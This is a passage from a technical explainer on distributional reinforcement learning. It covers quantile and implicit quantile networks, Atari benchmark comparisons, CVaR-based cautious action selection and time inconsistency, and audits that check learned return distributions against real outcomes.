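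Convergence doesn't guarantee that the quantiles are exact. Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 0.6 and to state Y with probability 0.4, and Y always returns 0. If X always returns 10, the median return of the action is 10. If X instead returns 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, the median at X is still 10, but the median for the action falls to 0. The medians at X and Y are therefore not enough to calculate the median one step earlier. Rowland and colleagues proved in 2019 that, within a broad class of statistics, moments such as the mean and the mean square are the only ones that Bellman updates can learn exactly. Quantile methods therefore treat the learned quantiles as equally likely outcomes, which introduces an approximation error at each step.

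Rare events cause a larger error. With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.25%, so a failure with a probability of 0.2% falls below all of them. If the failure has a return of −6,000, it lowers the true mean by about 12 but doesn't affect the learned mean. C51 would preserve the mean if its range extended to −6,000.

Even when a quantile covers the failure, learning it can be slow. Under the basic loss, the size of each update doesn't depend on how far away the target is. Suppose the estimate of the 0.25% quantile on route A starts at 10 and the step size is 0.1. Each collision lowers the estimate by just under 0.1, so it takes roughly 15,000 runs, including more than 700 collisions, to reach −60. A larger step size would speed this up but make the estimate noisier.

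A third problem is that the estimated quantiles can come out in the wrong order. The 10% quantile can end up above the 20% quantile, for example, which no real distribution allows. Nguyen, Gupta and Venkatesh (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning via Moment Matching*, point out that QR-DQN's loss encourages the right order but doesn't guarantee it. Their method avoids the issue by learning a set of sample returns that aren't assigned to quantile levels. Its loss pulls the samples towards the targets and pushes them away from each other so that they don't collapse to one value. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) cites other methods that keep the quantiles but force them into order.

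### Implicit quantile networks

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed list of quantiles with a network that takes any quantile level between 0 and 1 as an extra input. The network, usually abbreviated IQN, encodes the level with 64 cosine functions, passes the result through a learned layer and multiplies it by the features of the state. It then outputs the return at that level for each action.

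At every update, the algorithm draws random quantile levels for the current state and others for the next state, and applies the quantile loss to each pair. Eight of each were enough to get most of the long-term benefit. To choose an action, the algorithm draws 32 levels and averages the corresponding returns. Drawing only from the low levels would make the choice cautious.

This removes the fixed grid, so a network with enough capacity and training could in principle represent any distribution. But random levels often miss the tail. A set of eight has only about an 8% chance of including a level below 1%, so most updates don't train that part of the distribution directly. Random levels also make action choice noisy. Suppose a perfectly trained network has learned both of the robot's routes. With 32 random levels, the estimated mean for A exceeds 6 only if at most one level falls in the lowest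 5%. This happens 52% of the time, so the robot would choose the route with the lower mean in almost half of its decisions.

### Results on Atari

All three algorithms became known for their results on the same benchmark, a set of 57 Atari games. The researchers trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million frames. They tested it at regular intervals during training, kept its best result and expressed it as a percentage of a human baseline. In these tests, every agent chose actions by their mean return alone. The table shows the comparison from the 2018 IQN paper. Rainbow combines C51 with several other improvements to DQN.

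| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Training runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% | 5 |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% | 2 |

The distributional agent C51 beat DQN on 50 of the 57 games. It also kept an advantage when a quarter of its chosen actions were not carried out, so the gain didn't depend on the games being predictable.

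Smaller differences are less reliable. The QR-DQN paper reported a mean of 915% and a median of 211%, both higher than the later averages over three runs. It described the median as a 33% improvement on C51, but the rise from 178% to 211% is 33 percentage points, or about 19%. Scoring each run by its best test result also inflates every agent's score. The mean is especially sensitive to single games. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51 and later corrected it to 701%, because they had let episodes of Atlantis run past the standard 30 minutes. The correction cut the Atlantis score from 22,824% to 5,199%, which accounts for the whole change in the mean.

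The agents' ranking also depends on which summary statistic is used. On the games where agents still fell short of humans, C51 had a smaller average shortfall than QR-DQN, and IQN had the smallest, ahead of Rainbow.

### How much data quantile estimates need

For years the theory of quantile methods dealt mostly with whether they converge, and much less with how accurate their estimates are after a given amount of data. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, determine this accuracy for a simplified setting. The policy is fixed, the numbers of states and actions are finite, and a simulator supplies n samples for each state-action pair. The method uses these samples to estimate the reward and transition probabilities, then solves for the m quantiles that satisfy the approximate Bellman equation.

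With m quantiles and n samples, the error in the estimated quantiles is at most proportional to √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of samples halves this bound, and doubling the number of quantiles requires twice as many samples to maintain it. The error here is the difference between the estimated quantiles and those the method would find with unlimited data. Representing the true distribution with only m quantiles adds a separate error, which more samples can't reduce.

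With enough data, the errors follow a normal distribution with the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve. Cheng and colleagues use this to construct confidence intervals for averages of smooth functions of the return. Such averages include the mean return but not the probability that the return falls below a threshold, which is the average of a function that jumps at that threshold.

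The guarantee on how quickly the errors approach a normal distribution is much weaker. For m quantiles and n samples, its bound is proportional to m^(13/4) / n^(1/4), so doubling the number of quantiles requires 8,192 (2¹³) times as many samples to keep the bound constant. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it gives little assurance about intervals based on hundreds of quantiles. The results also don't extend to neural networks trained while the policy changes, as in QR-DQN.

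### Why average return improves

The Atari gains are puzzling because the agents used only the mean when they chose an action, and the projection in the worked example preserved the mean exactly. If the critic were a table with known probabilities, and no return left the range, C51's means would follow the ordinary Bellman updates at every step. Bellemare and colleagues therefore argued that learning the distribution matters only when the critic is an approximation. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examined where the two approaches behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues summarise it as linking the success of distributional methods to nonlinear approximators such as neural networks.

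A change of loss function accounts for some of the gain. Bellemare and colleagues tested a version of C51 with only two atoms, at the ends of the range. One probability then determines the whole distribution, so the critic learns only a rescaled mean, but it still trains with cross-entropy instead of squared error. This version beat DQN in three of five games. The full C51 beat DQN in all five, and performance rose with the number of atoms, which a change of loss alone wouldn't explain. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) similarly concluded from theory that a better-behaved loss can't be the only reason for C51's results. It analysed a distributional algorithm without C51's KL loss and proved that the algorithm converges for a fixed policy, but with a worse error bound than an algorithm that learns only the mean.

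The loss could help by making optimisation more stable. Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, compared the gradients of the two losses. With squared error, the gradient grows with the size of the mistake, so a critic that predicts 10 and encounters −60 makes a very large adjustment, whereas the gradient of C51's loss is bounded. They proved that the distributional loss can also speed up convergence, but only if the critic approximates the distribution well. If the approximation is poor, training may settle at a bad solution.

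Sun and colleagues then tested critics on eight simulated control tasks, with five runs each. An IQN critic beat the ordinary critic on all eight tasks, but a C51 critic did worse than the ordinary one on three. Both distributional critics had smaller gradients than the ordinary critic on every task, so small gradients weren't sufficient for a better policy. The researchers suspect that C51 represented the distributions poorly on the three tasks where it did worse, but they couldn't measure this error directly. Bounded gradients also don't easily explain the advantage of distributional methods over DQN on Atari. As the QR-DQN paper points out, DQN already clips its gradients, which limits the effect of large errors in much the same way.

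Another possible explanation is that predicting many features of the return forces the network to learn more useful features of the state, even if the agent never uses the extra predictions. The IQN experiments partly tested this. Dabney and colleagues expected that the advantage over DQN might vanish with one random level per update, because the network would then make only one prediction at a time. On six games, more levels sped up early learning, but by the end of training IQN with a single level still scored about three times as much as DQN, an improvement roughly half as large as QR-DQN's. This suggests that the number of simultaneous predictions explains only part of the gain. Better representations may still contribute, because the level changes between updates and the network still has to learn the whole distribution over time.

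Quantile methods may also help without neural networks. Cheng and colleagues cite a result by Rowland and others that quantile learning can estimate even the mean more accurately than the standard method. It adds some bias but can reduce random error by more. A plausible reason is that one extreme return can move a quantile only a short distance but can shift a running average a long way. On route A, where the extreme returns are the collisions, this limit on each step is also why the lowest quantile took 15,000 runs to reach −60.

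## Choosing cautious actions from a return distribution

A robot's caution has to come from the rule that selects its actions. A distributional critic isn't enough, because the robot can still choose actions by their mean return, as the agents in the Atari tests did.

### Acting on the lower quantiles

The simplest cautious rule is to score each action by the CVaR of its return distribution and take the action with the highest score. With QR-DQN, which learns 200 equally likely returns per action, CVaR at 10% is the average of the lowest 20.

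With IQN, the program only has to change which quantile levels it samples. To estimate CVaR at 10%, it multiplies the random levels by 0.1, so they all fall between 0 and 10%, and averages the network's returns at those levels. On route A, about half of the 32 levels fall below 5%, where the return is −60, and the rest give 10. The average is around −25, well below the 6 for route B. When the robot used the mean, sampling error made its choice of route almost random. With CVaR, it would pick A only if at most one of the 32 levels fell below 5%, which happens about once in 130 million decisions.

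The cautious rule also affects training, because the critic's targets depend on which action the robot will take next. In their IQN experiments, Dabney and colleagues used the rule to compute these targets, so the critic learned the returns of an agent that keeps acting cautiously. An engineer can change the level of caution after training without changing the network, but the learned distributions will describe a policy that the robot no longer follows.

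If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the program can't score every one. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an actor to choose actions with a high CVaR, averaged over several critics. The actor drove a simulated car through intersections without traffic lights.

Dabney and colleagues compared the average scores of different rules for choosing actions on six Atari games. The two cautious rules were CVaR at 10% and a milder rule that gives every quantile some weight but favours the low ones. Both clearly beat the ordinary IQN on Asterix and Assault, even though the ordinary IQN aims for the highest average. CVaR at 10% scored somewhat lower than the ordinary IQN on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The researchers couldn't explain the gains, but suggested that caution may help an agent stay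 alive longer, which earns more points in many games. Since they reported only averages, the experiment doesn't show whether the cautious rules improved the worst episodes.

### When the rule contradicts the plan

Suppose half of all episodes end with a return of −10 whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 5 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The designer wants the highest CVaR at 60%.

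At the start, the worst 60% of episodes consist of the 50% that end at −10 and another 10% from the half in which the agent has a choice. If the agent plans to take the sure 5, CVaR is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = −7.5. If it plans to gamble, the extra 10% are exactly the episodes in which the gamble pays 0, so CVaR falls to (0.5 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0) / 0.6 = −8.3, which makes the sure 5 the better plan.

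Now suppose the agent reaches the choice, where an outcome of −10 is no longer possible, and applies the same rule again. The worst 60% of the gamble's outcomes are the 20% that return 0 and another 40% that return 10, so its CVaR is 0.4 × 10 / 0.6 ≈ 6.7. This is more than 5, so the agent gambles. It has learned only that this episode isn't in the bad half, which tells it nothing new about either option. This conflict between the earlier plan and the later decision is called time inconsistency.

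It can also distort earlier decisions. Suppose the agent could avoid entering at the start by accepting a sure −8. Entering and later taking the sure 5 would score higher, at −7.5. But a critic trained on the agent's behaviour scores entering at −8.3, because the agent will gamble once it enters. The agent therefore accepts −8, although entering would have returned −1 on average with the gamble and −2.5 with the sure 5.

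Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, cite Lim and Malik's result that applying a fixed risk measure at each step need not optimise any consistent measure of risk over the whole episode. Many distributional agents use this method anyway because it is easy to add.

### Keeping later decisions consistent

One remedy is to carry the remaining risk level forward. In the example, the episodes that end at −10 use up 50 of the 60 percentage points, which leaves 10 for the half with the choice. Those 10 points are a fifth of that half, so the agent should judge the choice by CVaR at 20%. At that level the gamble scores 0, so the agent takes the sure 5, as planned. The policy then needs the risk level as an extra input, and the critic has to cover every risk level the agent might reach.

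In 2015, Chow and co-authors published a dynamic programme, a method that works backwards through the states, for finding the best CVaR policy at every state and risk level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can overestimate the CVaR and select a worse action. In one of their examples, it computes a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0.

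The same error appears in the gamble example if the half of episodes without a choice return a sure 7 instead of −10 and the designer wants the highest CVaR at 50%. Taking the sure 5 gives a CVaR of 5 and taking the gamble gives 5.6, but the dynamic programme predicts 6.2, which no policy achieves. In the dual form of CVaR, an imaginary opponent decides how to divide the worst half of outcomes between the two branches. The true calculation fixes the policy before the opponent responds, whereas the dynamic programme lets the agent choose its action after seeing the opponent's division, an advantage it won't have in practice. In this case, the two actions also score equally at the risk level the programme assigns to the choice, so it may pick the sure 5.

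*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proved that, in some problems, no single policy based on the state and the remaining risk level is optimal for every starting risk level, because different starting levels require contradictory actions. According to the paper, the approach is still useful in practice, but a designer has to measure the resulting policy's CVaR separately instead of trusting the predicted value.

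Bäuerle and Ott published a second remedy in 2011 that avoids this problem. It uses the formula that replaces the quantile with a number t, and keeps t fixed during the episode. The agent then minimises the expected shortfall of its final return below t. In the original example with −10, the right t is 5. The sure 5 then has a lower expected shortfall than the gamble both at the start of the episode (7.5 against 8) and when the agent makes the choice (0 against 1).

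The state must again include the return accumulated so far, since an agent that has already collected 3 points needs only 2 more to reach 5. The agent also receives no training signal until the end of the episode, and the right t depends on the best policy, which is unknown when training begins.

Because t is unknown, Moghimi and Ku alternate between training the policy for a fixed t and updating t using the critic's estimate of the return distribution at the start. For spectral measures, they replace t with a weighted set of thresholds. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, no round of updates lowers the score. They tested their algorithms on simulated trading and control tasks, including one where going too fast brought a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step. They report that the algorithms consistently outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods, both when the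 agent could explore and when it learned from a fixed dataset.

Nested risk measures, which Majumdar and Pavone favour, assess risk step by step. In the example, the gamble scores 6.7 at the choice, so its score at the start is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.1 × 6.7) / 0.6 = −7.2, against −7.5 for the sure 5. The agent therefore plans to gamble and later does so. This removes the contradiction, but only by changing the goal, and the policy's CVaR over whole episodes is still −8.3.

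Nested measures can also be very pessimistic, because they weight bad outcomes more heavily at every step. For a policy with ten independent 10% chances of losing 1 point, CVaR at 10% over the whole episode is about −2.8. The nested version gives −10, the return when all ten losses occur, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

### Learning from whole episodes

Policy-gradient methods can avoid time inconsistency by scoring only complete episodes. The program runs N episodes, finds the quantile q of their returns at level τ, and adjusts the policy using the episodes at or below q:

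gradient ≈ (1/(τN)) · Σ over the worst episodes of (Rᵢ − q) · Σ over steps of ∇ log π(a|s)

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the return fell below q.

Policy gradients for CVaR waste most of the data because only the episodes with the worst returns contribute. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) update their policies after every 20 episodes. At a CVaR level of 10%, only the worst two episodes can contribute, and if the better of those two sets the quantile q, its own term is zero. The policy therefore learns what to avoid but never learns directly from successful episodes.

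The gradient is sometimes zero. Suppose 12 of 100 runs on route A end in a collision and return −60. The ten worst runs then all return −60 and q is also −60, so every term in the sum is zero. The policy therefore gets no signal to avoid collisions, even though they are unusually common in this batch.

Researchers have tried several ways to use more of the data:

- Greenberg and colleagues made dangerous conditions more frequent during training, which requires some control over the environment's randomness.
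- Luo and colleagues mixed a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. This helps mainly if the cautious and risk-neutral actions are the same in most states.
- Mead and colleagues capped the return at q, so that ordinary training on the capped return also maximises CVaR. With a cap of 5, the gamble in the earlier example pays 5 or 0 and loses to the sure 5. Every episode contributes, but the method needs the quantile of the best policy in advance.

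Luo and Delage's method works with the individual quantiles that CVaR averages. Unlike CVaR, quantiles have a workable Bellman equation, so a critic can learn them from every step of every episode. The method draws a starting quantile level at random from the tail, uses the critic to track how the level changes as rewards arrive, and adds the resulting gradient to the usual CVaR gradient. It needs the tracked level only during training. The final policy depends only on the current state, which keeps it simple but prevents it from following a plan that requires memory.

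The experiments used ten training runs per method on three simulated tasks. The first was a maze where the shortest path crossed a cell with a random reward, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. At a CVaR level of 10%, the plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a sensible policy because too many early episodes had the same low return. Return capping earned high returns but didn't settle on the safe path in every run. The new method quickly settled on the safe path.

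In the second task, a lander that touched down on the right side received an extra reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. Only the new method came close to landing on the left every time. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the plain CVaR gradient learned to avoid the noisy region, but slowly. The noise in these last two tasks had a mean of zero, so avoiding it did not lower the average return. The tasks therefore test whether a method can find the cautious policy, but give little evidence of how much average return caution sacrifices when the risky option has the higher average. Luo and Delage also leave open whether the quantile part of the algorithm converges from an arbitrary starting point.

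Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, kept all the episodes and weighted them by rank. Their moderately pessimistic weighting gives an episode at the 10% quantile about 3.6 times the influence of one at the 90% quantile. They compared it with standard methods in six Safety Gym environments, where simulated robots move among randomly placed obstacles. Training took 13% longer than with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Without a cost limit, the pessimistic weighting reduced harm and improved the total reward. The researchers attribute this to better exploration and more practice on situations the policy handles badly. This suggests that mild caution during training can sometimes raise the average return by changing what the policy learns, as it may have done on Atari.

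### What caution costs

In other tasks, caution clearly lowers the average return. Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained QR-DQN to plan simulated missions in which a spacecraft inspects up to four satellites in 25 days. A risky inspection earns a bonus of 2.5 if it succeeds, but it fails 15% of the time and loses 8 points. The planner scored each choice by the mean-variance criterion, with weight κ on the variance. Considered alone, a risky inspection of a target worth 2.5 has a mean of 3.05, but with κ = 0.1 it scores only 0.9, less than a safe inspection of the least valuable target.

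Abdin trained each planner three times and evaluated it on the same 4,000 simulated missions. The table also includes a planner that picked targets at random.

| Planner | Mean return | Missions with a negative return | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 8.96 | 12.9% | −1.21 |
| κ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 10.0% | 0.02 |
| κ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 7.5% | 2.42 |
| Random choice | 7.01 | 13.1% | −1.99 |

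The most cautious planner avoided about two in five of the losing missions, but its average return fell by a quarter, to slightly below that of choosing at random. It lost roughly 43 points of return for each losing mission avoided. This trade makes sense only if a losing mission is much worse for the operator than the rewards indicate.

These missions were small enough for Abdin to calculate the best possible mean return at each level of variance. The learned planners reached 94% to 96% of it, so most of the lost return came from lowering the variance and little from poor training. They also had fewer losing missions than the calculated optimum at a similar variance, 10.0% against 14.2% in one comparison. The optimum minimised variance across all missions, including harmless differences between easy and hard ones, while the learned planners penalised only the uncertainty remaining at each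 decision. Mean-variance planning is time-inconsistent too, but in this case the step-by-step rule served the operator better than the consistent one.

Too much caution can also make a system less safe. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an IQN to steer a simulated boat around obstacles and through whirlpools it couldn't detect. They trained it with the risk-neutral rule, then tested it with different rules on 150 layouts at each level of difficulty.

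| Rule in the test | Success, easy | Success, hard | Mean reward, easy | Mean reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.7% | 73.3% | 75.8 | 48.0 |
| CVaR at 75% | 92.0% | 67.3% | 75.3 | 39.8 |
| CVaR at 50% | 54.7% | 43.3% | −39.3 | −7.1 |
| CVaR at 25% | 30.7% | 17.3% | −117.2 | −92.7 |

On the easy layouts with CVaR at 25%, only 1.3% of runs timed out, but about two thirds ended in a collision or outside the permitted area, compared with 7.3% when using the mean return. Successful runs averaged 83 seconds, compared with 35 when using the mean, so the boat also spent much longer among the hazards.

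Zhang and colleagues blame the mismatch between training and testing, and the fact that CVaR at 25% ignores three quarters of the learned distribution. The mismatch is a plausible cause, since the critic had learned what happens when the boat continues with the risk-neutral rule. In a second task, flying a drone indoors, they trained the IQN with a random CVaR level in each episode, and its best fixed level there was 50%. Their own method exposes the agent to many attitudes to risk early in training, but with CVaR at 25% it still succeeded on only 8.7% of the easy boat layouts.

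Their method did better with a gentler rule that scores each action by its mean under the worst small change to the quantile weights. On route A, the allowed change would raise the collision probability from 5% to about 7%, while CVaR at 25% raises it to 20%. With the gentler rule, the boat succeeded on 86.7% of the hard layouts, compared with 82.7% when the same network used the mean. The gain is modest given that results varied by several percentage points between sets of layouts.

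The level of caution can also vary during a run. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ordinary IQN with a rule that becomes more cautious near obstacles. Its success rates were 92.7% on the easy layouts and 74.0% on the hard ones, about the same as when choosing actions by their mean return. A rule based on the spread of the worst predicted returns did slightly worse than the mean on both.

Li and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in driving, where a fixed safety filter that overrides the policy's actions can make a car brake too early and yield too often because it treats confident and uncertain decisions alike. Their framework trains several critics and adjusts the filter's strictness using both the spread within each critic's worst outcomes and the critics' disagreement about CVaR. After 20 clean runs on route A, a robot needs a separate measure of how much it doesn't know, which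 this disagreement could provide.

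## Checking the learned distribution against real outcomes

A cautious rule is only as good as the return distribution it uses. If a critic wrongly predicts collisions on a safe route, a robot that ranks routes by CVaR will avoid it. With a simulator, engineers can check the critic's predictions by restarting many times from the same state and comparing the actual returns with the learned distribution.

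### Why a learned spread can be wrong

A critic's targets use its own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate passes back to earlier states. The policy also changes during training. For example, the robot's preferred route may alternate between A and B, so that the targets for the step before the junction blend both routes, including the collisions on A. If the robot then settles on B, its return is always 6, but the critic will keep predicting collisions until enough new targets replace the old ones.

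Using a finite set of quantiles adds another error. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proved that quantile learning converges for a fixed policy, though generally not to the true distribution. In one of its examples, a system moves at random between a state with reward 2 and a state with reward −1, and γ is 0.9. With two quantiles per state, the learned distribution for the state with reward 2 puts half its probability on a return of 20, which the system could earn only by staying in that state forever. The upper quantile ends up at 20 because its update depends only on its own value, and 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With 100 quantiles, one is still at 20, but the distribution overall is very close to the true one.

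Rowland and colleagues also proved that, with m quantiles, the average gap between the learned and true quantiles is at most

(largest possible return − smallest possible return) / (2m(1 − γ))

*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) attributes the 1 − γ in a similar bound to errors that build up because every update discards some information about the distribution. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 25% of the range of returns for 200 quantiles and 98% for 51, so it guarantees very little. Actual errors can be much smaller, especially if the environment is nearly deterministic. The largest error in any single quantile generally doesn't shrink as quantiles are added, although *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) reports that it vanishes under certain assumptions.

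### Chance and ignorance in one output

A critic's spread can also come from a lack of data. The network outputs quantiles for every state, including states it has hardly visited, where the gaps between them may have little to do with chance in the environment. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training two extra networks whose differences approximate what the data leave open. If y and y′ are the two networks' predictions at the same quantile level, then:

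- aleatoric variance ≈ the covariance of y and y′ across the quantile levels
- epistemic variance ≈ half the average of (y − y′)²

Suppose one network predicts returns of 3 and 9 for an action, and the other predicts 5 and 7. The aleatoric variance is 3 and the epistemic variance is 2. The variances of the two networks' predictions are 9 and 1, which average 5, so treating a single network's variance as aleatoric would, on average, include the epistemic variance too.

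Clements and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where the shorter path ran along a cliff and wind had a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. The risky path had a mean return of 4.8, and the safe path always returned 4. Two cautious agents subtracted half the estimated standard deviation from each mean, and both learned to take the safe path. But the agent that used the plain spread of the quantiles took longer to find it and fell more often while learning, presumably because the safe path also looked risky while it was unfamiliar.

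The method does not fully separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If the action in the numerical example really always returned 6, the aleatoric variance should be 0, but the estimate is 3. Two lists of quantiles in increasing order never have a negative covariance, so when both networks wrongly predict a spread of returns, part of that spread is counted as chance. The epistemic estimate also covers only the uncertainty about the next target, so it can be low in a state that leads to poorly understood states.

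Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, applied a similar idea to a simulated car at intersections with a blocked view. They trained several implicit quantile networks on different samples of the data and added a fixed random network to each so that their predictions would differ where data were missing. The car switches to a backup policy if either the spread of the averaged distribution or the disagreement between the networks exceeds a threshold. In tests, the disagreement could identify situations outside the car's training.

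However, Hoel and colleagues measure disagreement only between the mean returns. The two networks in the example both have a mean of 6, so this measure is 0 even though the networks predict different worst outcomes. Comparing their CVaR, as Li and colleagues do in their driving framework, would reveal the difference.

### An audit of trained critics

*Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026) measures how often the risks predicted by trained critics are real. It is a single-author preprint, and most of its evidence comes from small games.

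The audit concerns predicted trade-offs between the two actions with the highest mean returns. There is a trade-off if neither action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, so that a cautious rule might reject the action with the higher mean. Its size is the part of the Wasserstein distance that the difference in means doesn't explain:

excess = W₁(G₁, G₂) − |E[G₁] − E[G₂]|

For routes A and B, the excess is 7.1 − 0.5 = 6.6. If a collision returned 6 instead of −60, A would be at least as good as B at every quantile and the excess would be 0.

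Prasad trained 15 QR-DQN agents, nine C51 agents and nine IQN agents on MinAtar, which reduces Atari games to a 10-by-10 grid. The program collected 2,000 different states from each agent's play, ranked them by predicted excess and selected 49 from all parts of the ranking. It then restarted the game from saved copies of each selected state and played 2,000 episodes for each of that state's two best actions. After the forced first action, the agent followed its usual policy without exploring.

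Two tests compared the predictions with these episodes. The audit refuted a prediction if the predicted excess was above the 97.5th percentile of the excess in random resamples of the actual returns. It confirmed a trade-off if the measured excess was larger than the chance differences between two halves of the same action's returns. A correction limited the false discoveries from testing many states.

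In the top 2% of the QR-DQN agents' rankings, the audit refuted 84% of the predicted trade-offs in both Breakout and Seaquest, and 66% in Asterix. It confirmed none in the 245 states it examined per game. The correlation between predicted and measured excess was close to zero in all three games. C51 and IQN gave similar results, with no confirmed trade-off in 882 states.

| Critic and game | Refuted, top 2% | Refuted, other states | Safer action chosen by CVaR at 10% | Safer action chosen by mean |
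|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 84% | 20% | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 84% | 15% | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 66% | 5% | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 81% | 10% | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 57% | 5% | 36% | 57% |
| IQN, Breakout | 64% | 7% | 79% | 42% |
| IQN, Seaquest | 79% | 7% | 51% | 49% |
| IQN, Asterix | 40% | 8% | 47% | 73% |

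The test can rarely refute a small prediction, so the difference between the top 2% and the other states doesn't mean that the smaller predictions were right. When Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states, the test refuted 81% of the largest ones, compared with 79% before shuffling. The agents' largest predictions therefore fit their states no better than randomly assigned ones.

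The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the ball was already lost. In 14 of the 70 top-ranked states, every episode had the same return, yet QR-DQN predicted a trade-off, with an excess of up to 0.44. A shortage of quantiles can't explain this, because one quantile is enough to represent a return that never varies. Prasad blames what the three algorithms have in common, which is that their neural networks learn from their own estimates while the policy changes, but the experiments don't separate these causes. When one agent predicted a large trade-off, agents trained on the same game from other random starts typically predicted one only about 4% as large, which suggests that much of the predicted risk is specific to each training run.

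The last two columns of the table cover top-ranked states where the two actions actually differed in CVaR. Choosing by QR-DQN's CVaR gave the safer action far more often than choosing by its mean in Breakout, but less often in Seaquest. CVaR also depends on the overall level of returns, so it can rank two actions correctly even if the predicted trade-off is false. Each percentage comes from at most 35 states. The evidence that CVaR did worse than a coin toss in Seaquest is weak for 10% CVaR (p = 0.045) but stronger for 25% CVaR.

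Prasad also audited two ready-made QR-DQN agents on full Atari games. The test refuted all 14 of the top predictions in Breakout and two of 14 in Seaquest. But these agents had trained without the random action repeats that the audit added, so they could not have learned about that source of risk.

### Gambles of known size

An audit that confirms nothing might be unable to detect real risk. To rule this out, Prasad built a ten-step corridor. At each step, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 0.5 plus or minus a stake, with equal probability. The stakes vary from 0 to 2, and the agent can see all of them. Both options have the same mean reward, so any positive stake creates a trade-off of known size.

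The same procedure confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and in the other four the stake was zero. The correlation between predicted and measured excess was 0.92. Where the options actually differed in CVaR, the critic's CVaR correctly identified the safer one at least 99% of the time. With stakes between 0.05 and 0.4, the audit confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs at every stake, and the correlation was 0.89.

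The contrast with the games suggests that these critics can learn large, visible risks but produce false alarms where there is little real risk. As Prasad acknowledges, the low confirmation rate in the games is partly due to the games themselves. But this doesn't explain the false alarms, because the critics predicted risks that the restarted episodes didn't contain.

Even in the corridor, the critics were better at ranking risks than at estimating their size. At a stake of 0.4, the measured excess averaged 0.35, but the critics predicted 0.165. A designer who used such predictions to check a numerical limit would underestimate the risk.

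The corridor is also much easier than most safety problems. Every gamble is a coin toss that is settled immediately, and its stake is part of the observation. A collision, by contrast, might happen in one run out of a thousand, several steps after the action that caused it. The audit doesn't show whether a critic can learn that kind of risk.

### Attempted repairs

Prasad tried several remedies on the three games, including training QR-DQN to choose actions by CVaR at 25% and averaging the quantiles of five networks. Another remedy, recalibration, fits an increasing function from predicted to measured excess on some of the audited states, then applies it to the rest.

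| Share of top predictions refuted | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with CVaR at 25% | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| One network from the group of five | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of all five | 81% | 98% | 57% |
| Before recalibration | 82% | 82% | 65% |
| After recalibration | 23% | 37% | 11% |

Training for caution didn't make the predictions more accurate. Averaging five networks helped in two games and led to eight confirmed trade-offs in Breakout, but the correlation with the measured excess stayed near zero. The networks differed only in their starting weights and learned from the same batches of experience. The ensemble of Hoel and colleagues uses different data and adds random networks, so this result doesn't show how well their method would do.

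Recalibration had the lowest refutation rates, but it achieved them by shrinking the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size. That removes false alarms without showing where the real risks are. Recalibration worked well in the corridor, where the predictions ranked the risks correctly. It roughly doubled the predictions for the small stakes there, which corrected much of the underestimate, and still identified 98% of the real trade-offs.

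Training the critic directly on returns from restarted episodes reduced the Wasserstein distance between its predictions and the actual returns from 2.13 to 1.12 in states outside this extra training, so the network can represent the distributions better than it normally does. But the share of refuted trade-offs rose from 25% to 33%. A trade-off depends on a small difference between two distributions, and that difference can stay wrong even when both distributions become more accurate.

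### A checking procedure

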